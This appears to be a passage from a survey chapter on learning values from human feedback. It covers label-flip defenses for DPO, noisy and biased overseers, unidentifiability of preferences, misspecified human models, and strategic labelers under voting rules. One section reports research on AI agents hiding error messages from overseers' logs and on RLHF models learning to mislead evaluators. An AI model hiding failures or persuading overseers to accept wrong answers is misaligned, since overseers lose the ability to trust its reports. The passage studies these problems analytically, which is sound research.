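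Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, give a defense for DPO with a guarantee that can be calculated. They assume that an attacker reverses at most K of N labels, and that the model scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. Reversing a label then changes the training signal by an amount that depends only on how much the two responses' features differ, so the developer can compute it for every pair before training. The defense, Trim-K, removes the K pairs for which a reversal would change the signal most, without trying to identify the false labels.

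Let S be the sum of the K largest impacts and d the next largest. Trim-K keeps the training signal within

(Kd + S)/N + Kd/(N − K)

of the signal from the full, uncorrupted data. The first term is the cost of losing good data, and the second is the harm from false labels that survive. If every pair has the same impact s, the limit is 0.31s when the attacker can reverse 10% of labels and 1.03s at 30%. The guarantee on how far the chatbot's behavior can drift depends on the square of this limit, so it becomes about eleven times weaker, other things being equal.

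This formula doesn't show that trimming helps. Without any defense, reversing K labels can shift the signal by at most S/N, which is never more than the limit for Trim-K. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rank the methods, so the case for trimming depends on experiments.

Those experiments reversed 30% of 160,000 training comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and measured how far the result diverged from a model trained on correct labels. When the attack targeted the pairs with the greatest impact, Trim-K cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the easiest attack for it to defeat, because Trim-K removes exactly the pairs that the attacker changed. Against an attack designed to push the model towards a chosen behavior, combining trimming with a penalty for moving far from the starting model worked best, with a divergence of 0.118 compared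 with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

With smaller attacks, the defense could do more harm than the false labels. The developer also has to guess K. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the developer discards more good data than necessary. As shown earlier, agreement between labelers is a poor guide to the number of wrong labels.

### Allowing for a bias in every answer

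Trim-K still assumes that most labels are right. If labelers generally favor longer responses, every label may be slightly biased. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) allow for this in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* by assuming that the true probability of each choice is within ρ of the probability observed among labelers. With ρ = 0.075, if labelers choose A over B 55% of the time, the true probability could be anywhere from 47.5% to 62.5%, so B might be the better response.

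This method trains the chatbot to minimize its loss under the worst probabilities in these ranges, which is simple to compute. Let h measure how much more training has raised the chatbot's tendency to give one response than the other, and let β be a constant from the training method. The loss for one label differs from the loss for the opposite label by βh, so shifting the probability by ρ in the direction that raises the loss adds ρβ|h|. The worst-case objective is the ordinary loss plus the average of this penalty, which discourages large shifts toward one response over the other.

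The penalty grows in proportion to ρ. The method also requires every choice to be uncertain by more than ρ, which rules out pairs on which labelers almost always agree. Unlike a flip rate, the limit ρ allows for systematic errors, as long as they are small on every pair. The errors exceed that limit if an overseer chooses the wrong answer most of the time because it sounds confident.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a small model that chose between 12 responses to each prompt, with labels biased by up to 7.5 percentage points towards style over substance. Under the worst-case labels, the robust version had a loss of 0.6932, compared with 0.6960 for the ordinary version. Under the ideal labels, the robust version did slightly worse, at 0.6931 compared with 0.6923. It began to do better than the ordinary version when the labels used for evaluation were about 23% of the way from ideal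 to worst case.

But 0.6931 is also ln 2, the loss of an untrained model. The average size of h fell from 0.49 to 0.0025, so the robust model avoided the bias by learning almost nothing from the labelers' answers. The experiment confirms that the penalty makes a model less sensitive to biased labels, but a developer would also need evidence that the model can still learn something useful.

### Tests on human-like teachers

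Testing every new algorithm on real people would be slow and expensive. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of simulated teachers with various human-like irrationalities, so that researchers could measure how well an algorithm withstands each one. Earlier tests had often used teachers who always answered correctly. Xie and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that PEBBLE's performance dropped by 20% when 10% of the answers were wrong.

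Later methods tried to repair the data. Xie and colleagues describe one that trains a second model to filter out suspicious labels and another that blends comparisons so that no single label matters too much. They object that the filter requires extra training and that blending can spread false labels. Most of this work, including the batch-cutting experiments, still relies on simulated teachers, which make only the mistakes researchers anticipated and programmed.

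Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, based their simulated teachers on findings from moral psychology. They compared choosing questions at random with two other methods. One picks the pair of options closest to the current model's boundary between the two answers, and the other uses a Bayesian method to find the most informative pair.

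The Bayesian method still learned faster than random questioning when the simulated people were inconsistent only between options they valued almost equally, or when their weights varied slightly from one question to the next. Larger variation in the weights removed the advantage. Choosing questions this way also stopped helping when the learner used a very different kind of model from the person, such as a weighted sum when the person followed a few yes/no rules.

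Keswani and colleagues also simulated people who changed their minds after the first few questions, by simplifying their standards, making them more complex or replacing them. With few features to consider, the Bayesian method recovered quickly. With many features and a drastic change, both methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse. They had chosen each question based on earlier answers, which no longer described the person. The kidney studies found signs of slow drift between sessions, so a developer who asks the same overseers over several weeks could mix in some random questions as a safeguard.

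Comparisons can also correct mistakes that people made when answering in another form. Some universities assign course schedules with Course Match, but students make significant mistakes when they report their preferences to it. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) adds a learner that asks each student to compare pairs of schedules chosen for that student. In simulations based on real data, ten comparisons per student raised average utility by 7–11% and the utility of the worst-off student by 17–29%. The comparisons help because students get a second chance to express the same preferences in a different way. But a student who misremembers when a course meets, or underestimates its workload, would probably make the same mistake in the comparisons.

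## When can no number of questions recover the right values?

Suppose one overseer prefers answers that admit uncertainty and always chooses accordingly. A second overseer prefers answers that hide it, but gets every comparison backwards. Both always choose the answer that admits uncertainty. A learner that sees only their choices can't tell them apart, so whatever it concludes will be wrong about at least one of them.

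The answers a learner sees depend on the teacher's target and on how the teacher turns that target into answers. If two different combinations of these give the same probability to every possible set of answers, no learner can tell which one it faces. In terms of odds,

odds after the answers = odds before × P(answers | first combination) / P(answers | second combination),

and the fraction equals 1 however many questions the learner asks. More answers only give it a more precise estimate of something that is the same in both cases.

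Random mistakes in the answers don't help distinguish an overseer's values from the exact opposite values. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that an overseer with utilities u chooses A over B depends on u(A) − u(B). Suppose a second overseer has utilities −u, but picks the answer they like less as often as the model says they should pick the one they like more. Both overseers then choose A over B with the same probability for every pair.

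Nobody is wrong about everything, but a tie over one kind of question is quite plausible. The overseer from earlier who always falls for a confident tone gives the same answers as someone who truly prefers it. The earlier guarantees for persistent errors avoid such ties by assuming limits on how many answers are wrong or where the wrong ones fall.

### Any values can fit any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The policy specifies what the person does in every situation, including how they answer questions. The learner knows the whole policy, p(R), and has to work out p and R.

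Their theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Even perfect knowledge of someone's behavior therefore does not rule out any reward function. Whatever an AI system then does on that person's behalf, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behavior.

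Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he probably has them. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand, yet each explains the call when combined with the belief that goes with it.

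We could tell these two explanations apart by watching Alice play when she can see Bob's cards. But this works only if she acts sensibly on what she sees, which is already an assumption about her planner.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A natural reply is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both p and R. Applying p to R gives the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. Some absurd explanations come very close to that minimum:

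- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply produces the policy.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and always takes the most rewarding action.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and always takes the least rewarding action.

A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to record how strong each of the person's biases is in each situation. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim about program length but label it a conjecture.

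Armstrong and Mindermann don't need the conjecture to show that simplicity can't separate R from its opposite. Reversing the reward function in any explanation, and also reversing what the planner does with it, leaves the behavior unchanged and adds very little code. Even a small difference in length can matter, since simplicity priors usually halve an explanation's weight for each extra bit, and ten bits would give odds of about 1,000 to 1. But which explanation is shorter depends on the programming language, and nothing ensures that it is the true one. They also show that counting a program's running time doesn't solve the problem.

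People regularly work out what others want and what mistakes they make, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Knowing how someone makes a decision could also help. If Alice's method is to estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it exceeds 50%, she wants the money. But identifying which part of her brain represents "chance of winning" takes further assumptions.

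### Learning the bias from examples

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests how little a learner can assume. In the motivating example, a student expects a paper to take two weeks, allows a month, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student is late because people underestimate how long tasks take, but a learner that assumes the student overvalues short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing at night.

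Assuming that a person plans the same way across similar tasks isn't enough to recover their values, because a person who always pursues a reward behaves identically to one who always avoids its opposite. The learner must also either know the true reward for some tasks or assume that the person is close to optimal.

The experiments simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted or overconfident. A neural network learned how each one planned. The table shows how much of the available reward an agent collected when it acted on the reward function the learner had inferred.

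| What the learner assumed | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67% |
| The demonstrator is rational apart from random noise | 80% |
| Nothing about the bias, but it knew the reward in 7,000 of 8,000 examples | 90% |
| The demonstrator is near-optimal, with any bias left to learn | 86% |
| Neither known rewards nor near-optimality | 3% |

The last row is what we would expect from the theorem. The other rows show that learning the bias can work better than assuming the wrong one, although the neural network also introduced error. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner that assumed optimality got 98%, about ten percentage points more than the learned planners.

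The same exact program also got at least 96% for four of the five biased demonstrators that acted without noise, although its assumption was false for all of them. It got 9% for a demonstrator that was unbiased but noisy. So a wrong assumption can do almost no harm or ruin the result, and a developer learning from real people can't check which has happened, because nobody knows those people's true reward.

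### When the model of the human is slightly wrong

Research on whether a nearly correct model of how people behave gives nearly correct values has focused mainly on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's actions instead of their answers. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging result on this question.

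The discouraging result applies when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any dataset and any model of the human, there is a possible human whose behavior is as close to the model as desired, but for whom the squared error in the learner's inferred reward exceeds half the largest value possible. Hong and colleagues construct this human by making the exact actions in the dataset far more likely under one unusual reward function. In their example, the human is a billion times more likely to pick an action in a tiny window around the observed one, and the window can be so narrow that overall behavior barely changes.

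Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the human's quirks have to land on exactly the actions that the learner happens to see. Their encouraging result is that, under certain conditions,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D.

D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's behavior, averaged over situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how precisely the behavior identifies the reward. Halving D halves the limit on the error. The main condition is, roughly, that if raising a reward has made some action less likely, raising it further never makes that action more likely again. Many natural biases seem to satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem where it fails.

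They tested the result on simulated biases and on recordings of ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The learner's estimate of the reward steadily improved as its model of the player changed from a near-perfect pilot to one more like these people. But the learner had to find only one number, the position of the landing pad. With so few possible rewards, two of them were unlikely to produce the same behavior.

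In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) allow every possible reward function and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure error on a scale where 0 means two reward functions rank all policies identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.71 means they are unrelated. If the learner is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

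For example, suppose the learner assumes that the person's discount factor is 0.99, so that 100 points one step from now are worth 99 today. Suppose also that a reward function gives 99 points for entering some state and takes away 100 for leaving it one step later. The learner calculates that these cancel, so it can't tell from the person's behavior whether their reward function includes them, even if the amounts are 99 million and 100 million. If the person's discount factor is actually 0.98, the later loss counts for only 98, so each visit is worth 1 point, or a million with the larger amounts. If the learned reward function includes such a pair, these visits could outweigh everything else in it, even though the person never wanted them.

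The two papers are consistent because Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which rules out the invisible pairs. Under that assumption, they prove that a small error in the discount factor makes only a small difference to behavior. Skalse and Abate reply that the assumption fails in most real cases. They also criticize the earlier paper's distance measure, under which a reward function can be very close to its opposite if both are small. But they accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their own negative results, as long as the true one is still included. A developer who describes values with a few well-chosen attributes is probably closer to the case Hong and colleagues describe than one who fits a large neural network, but is also more likely to leave out something that matters.

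Models such as Bradley–Terry have a temperature, which sets how consistently people pick the better option. Assuming the wrong temperature is a common mistake, but in theory it is harmless if the learner leaves the overall scale of the rewards free. The inferred rewards are then all too large or all too small by the same factor, so their ranking stays correct. In the earlier example with accuracy and brevity, the two weights had to add up to one, so a wrong temperature could have distorted them.

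Near ties are more fragile because a tiny error in the observed frequencies can reverse the conclusion. A person who chooses A over B 50.1% of the time may want the opposite of someone who does so 49.9% of the time. Under Skalse and Abate's measure, such a reversal is the largest possible error. It matters little if both people are almost indifferent, but it could matter a great deal if they have strong preferences and answer carelessly.

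*Human irrationality* (2021) uses simulations to test how a person's biases affect a learner trying to infer their values. When the learner knew which bias the simulated person had, the bias sometimes made inference harder and sometimes made it easier. Assuming that everyone was rational apart from noise did far more damage than the biases themselves. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward because a larger one was too far away for them to consider, and a learner that made this assumption concluded that the two were worth about the same.

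### What the overseer can't see

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was able to judge. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive product in flashy packaging because they couldn't evaluate the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't know this will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot mistakes the best choice available to the person for the worst one, and updates towards the opposite of their values. Other mistakes about the available options do less harm, so a designer who is unsure could err in a safer direction.

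Overseers of AI agents are often in the shopper's position. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an agent installs software while a human sees only a log, and the agent can hide error messages from the log. If the log shows a successful installation and nothing after it, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried something else, failed and hidden the error. The human's judgment depends on how likely they think each possibility is.

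Suppose an overseer values a clean stop at 5 and a failure at −5, and believes that 10% of logs that show no error come from hidden failures. They will score a log with no error at 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−5) = 4, so an agent that fails can raise its score from −5 to 4 by hiding the error. A second overseer minds errors only when they appear in the log, and values a clean stop and a hidden failure at 4 each. The second overseer gives each log the same score as the first does, so no number of scored logs will reveal whether an overseer minds hidden failures.

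Even a learner that knows the overseer's suspicion is 10% has only one equation, 0.9x + 0.1y = 4, for two unknowns. It needs to learn x, the value of a clean stop, some other way, such as from a case where the overseer can inspect the computer. If x turns out to be 5, then y must be −5. But if the learner assumes 10% when the overseer's suspicion is really 5%, it will calculate the wrong value for y.

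### When training makes mistakes more convincing

Overseers' errors may also grow during training, because RLHF rewards whatever overseers approve. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and overseers accept every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. They approve 64% of its answers. If training makes its wrong answers more persuasive, so that overseers accept half of them, approval rises to 80% with no gain in accuracy. Approval would also be about 80% if accuracy had risen to 78% and overseers still accepted only 10% of wrong answers. A developer who sees only the approvals can't tell whether the model became more accurate or its wrong answers became more persuasive.

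*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this happens under standard training. Wen and colleagues gave people only about three to ten minutes to check each answer to a reading question or programming problem, then compared their verdicts with known correct answers. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for reading questions and 18.3% for programs. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained models wrote programs that were partly wrong but passed all the tests the evaluators had designed. Their code was also harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that people look for.

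In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast serious doubt on these numbers. They found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit, and they think these bugs may explain much of the result. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. One corrected experiment doesn't show that RLHF never teaches models to mislead evaluators, and they don't dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to do so. But the 24.1% and 18.3% are no longer good estimates of how large the effect is under ordinary training.

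Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a further problem in an appendix, which arises when an AI system can influence people. If the system persuades someone to want something that is easy to provide, the person's new choices could show what they now value or that the system has overridden what they valued before. If the system gives even a small probability to the first explanation, it may expect to do best by changing people, because their new preferences are so easy to satisfy.

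### Does human feedback carry too little information?

Two papers from 2025 try to turn such concerns into numerical limits on learning from feedback. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats the overseer as a channel with two stages. People first compress their values into a judgment and then express that judgment as feedback. If the feedback carries at most C bits about the target, and the target could be any of M equally likely candidates, the chance of choosing the wrong one is at least

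1 − (C + 1) / log2 M.

With a million candidates and yes/no answers that are wrong 20% of the time, C is 0.28 and the limit is about 94%. The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that more labels alone can't overcome this limit.

That conclusion doesn't apply to the usual problem of asking many questions about one fixed target. In Cao's setup, each piece of feedback has its own freshly drawn target, which the learner has to guess from that piece alone. Labels about other targets don't help. If the target stays the same and the errors are independent, m answers can carry up to m × C bits. The limit then falls with every answer and reaches zero after about 68 answers, which is consistent with the earlier estimate of 72 questions for a noisy search.

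Cao also gives an upper limit on the error, but its margin doesn't shrink with more data. The margin depends on how much the model learns from the data, which Cao bounds by a quantity proportional to the number of labels. Dividing by the number of labels leaves a margin of at least √(C/2), with C now in natural units, or about 0.31 in this example. More informative feedback makes the margin larger.

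A limit that doesn't depend on the number of questions would hold if the overseer compressed their values only once. Suppose the target takes 20 bits to describe, but the overseer answers every question from a single judgment that captures only 15 of them. The answers can't carry more than 15 bits about the target, and the learner will choose wrongly at least 20% of the time. The missing bits might be things the overseer has never thought about. Asking the same overseer more questions won't supply them unless a question prompts the overseer to think further.

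### Bias on a hidden fraction of cases

In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) considers feedback that is biased on a hidden share α of cases, called the hard cases. The learner is in one of two worlds, whose reward functions differ only on the hard cases. Labels on these cases favor the better answer with probability 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other. Labels on all other cases are coin tosses, which is a strange choice because the learner can then learn nothing from the "easy" cases.

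Let γ be the value at stake on the hard cases. The paper's first theorem states that after n questions, the learner's expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

(γ/4) × exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε).

With α = 5% and ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.4% of γ after 1,000 questions. It shrinks quickly towards zero, so it doesn't show that any gap has to remain, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". In a second theorem, an oracle flags the hard cases, and the learner can reduce its loss by taking a majority vote on those alone. To cut the loss to 5% of γ, it needs about 150 labels on flagged cases, which it would find among roughly 3,000 cases.

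The fix fails if we take the definitions literally. The paper's proposed simulation has two possible answers, A and B, and the second world reverses which one is better in every hard case. The table shows a hard case with ε = 0.1.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer | A | B |
| Chance that the label favors the better answer | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that the label favors A | 60% | 60% |

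The learner sees only the last row, which is the same in both worlds. The two worlds are the pair of overseers from the start of this section, with some noise added. Every learner must lose at least γ/2 in one of them, however many questions it asks. Flagging the hard cases makes no difference, because a majority vote on them favors A in both worlds.

The proofs assume instead that the labels differ between the worlds, favoring A in one and B in the other. This would be true if the labels favored the better answer in both worlds, or the worse answer in both. But then the learner has to know which of the two they favor, and an oracle that only marks the hard cases doesn't provide that information. The paper describes simulations to test the theory but reports no results.

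### What can break a tie?

Trusted labels on some cases are the most direct remedy. In the two-world example, a single label from a reliable specialist on a hard case would show which world the learner is in. If 5% of cases are hard and the specialist checks cases at random, they need 59 checks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one hard case. An oracle that flags hard cases becomes useful here because it reduces the 59 checks to one.

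The developer must already know that the specialist is right, and that the overseer makes the same kind of error on the cases the specialist didn't check. Shah and colleagues rely on the second assumption when they learn a bias from tasks with known rewards. They concede that this is a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. Trusted labels on simple programs may be weak evidence of how an overseer judges complicated ones.

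A developer who knows which kinds of cases overseers get wrong can discard those answers or send the cases to someone else. This keeps the learner from adopting the errors, but it doesn't reveal the right answers. To recover those from the same labels, the developer must also know the direction of the errors. If overseers are wrong more often than right about some kind of case, the learner can reverse the majority answer. But if the developer is mistaken about the direction, this will replace correct labels with incorrect ones.

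Comparing the answers of several teachers whose errors are independent can show how reliable each teacher is, even if nobody knows any of the right answers. A teacher's edge is the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong. The rate at which two teachers agree minus the rate at which they disagree equals the product of their edges. Three teachers give three such products, which is enough to solve for the size of each edge. If the teachers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, their edges are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The square of the first teacher's edge is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the size of that edge is 0.8.

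But teachers who are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would produce the same three products, so the developer must know that at least one teacher is right more often than wrong. The teachers must also share the same target, and their errors must be independent. Errors are not independent if all three teachers trust a confident tone or if they coordinate their lies, and they may not be independent if the teachers are AI judges trained on similar data.

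A developer can also use a model of the overseers' bias to choose between sets of values that fit the answers equally well, if there are independent reasons to believe the model. Suppose specialists have established which answer is better in a set of pairs, and a developer rewrites some of the answers in a more confident tone. If overseers then choose the rewritten answers more often, the developer can estimate how much the tone affects their choices and subtract that effect from the reward. The estimate has to hold for real pairs as well as test pairs, and Skalse and Abate's results show that for some parts of a model, being nearly right isn't enough. The developer must also have decided that tone shouldn't count, because an overseer who values a confident tone would respond to the test in the same way. For that overseer, subtracting the effect would remove something they want.

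## What if teachers lie to steer the result?

A teacher who knows exactly what they want and never misclicks may still have a reason to lie when a developer combines several people's answers into one system. The result is a compromise, and a false answer can pull it towards what that teacher wants. A sole teacher would only be hurt by lying, because they get the system they describe. Asking the same question again doesn't help, because the teacher still has the same reason to lie.

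### Exaggeration under averages and medians

Ana, Ben and Cleo are deciding how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ana wants 0.2, Ben wants 0.4 and Cleo wants 0.6. The developer uses the average of their answers, which is 0.4 if all three are honest. If Cleo reports 1.0 instead, the setting becomes (0.2 + 0.4 + 1.0)/3 = 0.53, much closer to the 0.6 she wants.

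Ana and Ben can lie too. If Ana reports 0 and Ben reports 0.2, the average returns to 0.4, and none of the three can do better by changing only their own answer. But the developer then has a false record of what all three want.

If the developer takes the median, Cleo's lie changes nothing, because the middle of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 is still 0.4. She could move the median only by reporting less than 0.4, which would take it further from 0.6. This makes the median strategyproof here, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting.

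That protection depends on single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one favorite setting and likes the result less the further it moves from there in either direction. Suppose Dan's favorite is 1, his second choice is 0, and he hates anything in between. If two other people report 0 and 0.5, an honest report of 1 gives him a median of 0.5, while a false report of 0 gives him 0, which he prefers.

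### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Without some limit on what people may want, almost no method is strategyproof. Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) proved this for voting rules that use rankings, without chance, to pick a single winner. If at least three outcomes can win and voters may hold any ranking, a rule under which no voter can ever gain by lying must be a dictatorship, which always picks one fixed voter's favorite. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this theorem to RLHF.

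Dropping any of these conditions makes a strategyproof rule possible. When there are only two possible outcomes, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting against your favorite can only hurt its chances. If the rule may use chance, the developer can pick one voter at random and follow that person's choice. When preferences are single-peaked, the developer can choose the median of the voters' favorite outcomes.

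An AI system's answers differ in many ways, so preferences about them rarely fit on a single scale. But *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that strategyproof methods also exist when utility is a weighted sum of known features, an assumption several earlier results made. One such method holds a separate vote on each two-option choice the finished system will face, using a rule under which extra support never hurts an option. A labeler who votes for the option they like less may get a worse result on that choice but never a better one, and the lie doesn't affect the other votes.

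### Questions that reveal other people's answers

Developers can ask fewer questions by stopping once the result is certain and by using earlier answers to decide whom to ask next. In *Vote Elicitation*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) show that this can give teachers a reason to lie that they wouldn't have if they all voted at the same time.

In their example, three voters each approve any number of three options. The option with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random. Suppose the voters are again Ana, Ben and Cleo, now choosing between drafts A, B and C of a rule for a chatbot. Ana approves either A alone or C alone, and Ben approves either C alone or both B and C. Each of them is equally likely to vote either way. Cleo values A at 1, B at 1/4 and C at 0, and an honest Cleo approves only A. Approving B as well makes a difference only if Ben approves both B and C. The table shows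 what happens in that case.

| Ana approves | Cleo honestly approves only A | Cleo falsely approves B as well |
|---|---|---|
| A | A wins, worth 1 to Cleo | A and B tie, worth 5/8 |
| C | C wins, worth 0 | B and C tie, worth 1/8 |

In a simultaneous vote, Cleo doesn't know what Ana chose. Honesty is worth 1/2 to her on average and the lie is worth 3/8, so she tells the truth.

Now suppose the developer asks Ana first. If Ana approves A, the developer asks Cleo next, and Cleo's approval of A settles the vote. If Ana approves C, the developer asks Ben next, and asks Cleo only if the result is still open. If Cleo knows that two people answered before her, she can work out that Ana approved C and that Ben approved both B and C. Lying then gets her 1/8 instead of nothing.

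Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the extra incentive to lie disappears if people learn nothing except that someone is asking them. They note that this is hard to arrange, since people can infer something even from the time of day when they are asked. People can learn more when they are asked about one option at a time, because the choice of question can depend on what others said. Conitzer and Sandholm therefore propose basing each person's next question only on that person's own earlier answers, though other people's answers may still determine whether the questions stop. With this restriction, the developer may need to ask more questions.

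The searches described earlier meet this condition when there is a single overseer, but not when a developer spreads one search over a pool of labelers. A labeler who is asked "is 430 words too long?" could guess that colleagues have already placed the limit nearby. In RLHF, the outputs can also be a clue to other labelers' answers, since a partly trained chatbot reflects the labels it has learned from.

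### Is ordinary RLHF a Borda count?

In a Borda count, voters rank the options, and an option earns one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard preference learning produces the same ranking. If a developer pools everyone's comparisons and fits a single Bradley–Terry model, the model orders options by their average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any score.

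Voting theorists have long known that a Borda count can reward lying. Suppose five labelers rank four possible responses. Three rank them A, B, C, D, and two rank them B, A, C, D. With honest answers, A gets 13 points and B gets 12. Now suppose one of B's two supporters makes two false comparisons, claiming that C and D are both better than A. A drops to 11 points and B wins, and to the developer the false answers look like an unusual opinion.

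People with strong feelings have a particular reason to lie, because a comparison doesn't record how much someone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. The poorer minority may need that information to afford college. The Borda count favors leaving it out, but members of the minority could give their preferred answer more weight by ranking its closest rivals last.

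Wojtowicz and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if utilities are weighted sums of features, labelers always pick the option they prefer, and the training questions follow the same distribution as the choices the system will face. Their system chooses between two options at a time, picking each with the probability that the fitted model assigns it. In the example with five labelers, each response would then win as often overall as it does in the labels. The lie moves two of A's wins, one to C and one to D, and B gains nothing. The liar prefers A to both C and D, so lying leaves the liar worse off.

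Whether teachers gain by lying therefore depends on how the developer uses the scores. The harder the developer pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring responses, the more accurately the Borda result describes the chatbot.

### How much damage one liar can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues study k labelers who each answer n fixed comparisons. Each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic labeler answers as if they had different weights. The developer wants the system with the highest average reward across labelers.

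Two existing methods, maximizing the total reward and maximizing the worst-off labeler's reward, fail in this setting. Suppose a system maximizes the total reward, Ana cares only about accuracy, and Ben cares only about brevity. Response A scores 0.5 on both, and response B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on brevity. If both labelers are honest, A is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so the system gives A. If Ana pretends to dislike brevity as much as she likes accuracy, A appears to be worth nothing to her, and the totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B. The system then gives B, which raises Ana's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75.

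Labelers can exaggerate in this way even though each answer is only a choice between two responses, because the Bradley–Terry model treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences. A labeler who would pick the more accurate response 73% of the time if answering honestly can pick it every time, and the learner will greatly overestimate how much they care about accuracy.

In the worst case, one liar can destroy nearly all the value. Suppose ten labelers care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.1, and Ana cares only about brevity, with a weight of 1. Response A has just under 10 points of accuracy. Response B has 0.1 points of brevity and slightly more emoji points than A has accuracy points, but nobody cares about emoji. The true totals are about 10 for A and 0.1 for B. If Ana claims to care only about emoji, with a weight of 1, B narrowly wins and about 99% of the value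 is lost. The loss approaches 100% as B's brevity score approaches zero.

This construction works only if Ana's claimed weight matches the combined weight of the other ten labelers. If they also had weights of 1, her lie would fail. A cap on each labeler's weight therefore offers little protection when most people's true weights are far below it.

### The price of being strategyproof

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total reward, even with unlimited data. They treat each response as a candidate in an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and a later extension to rules that use chance.

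Ten labelers might each have a different favorite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, while all ten value one compromise response at 0.99. The compromise is worth 9.9 in total, but a method that follows one labeler, fixed or drawn at random, always chooses that labeler's favorite, which is worth about 1 in total.

Real disagreements may be milder. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted preferences to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In all four datasets, following the preferences of one randomly drawn person lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of each preference and differed in its strength. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the loss has no upper limit in theory, because a small group may care intensely about something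 that the majority mildly opposes.

### Taking the median of many features

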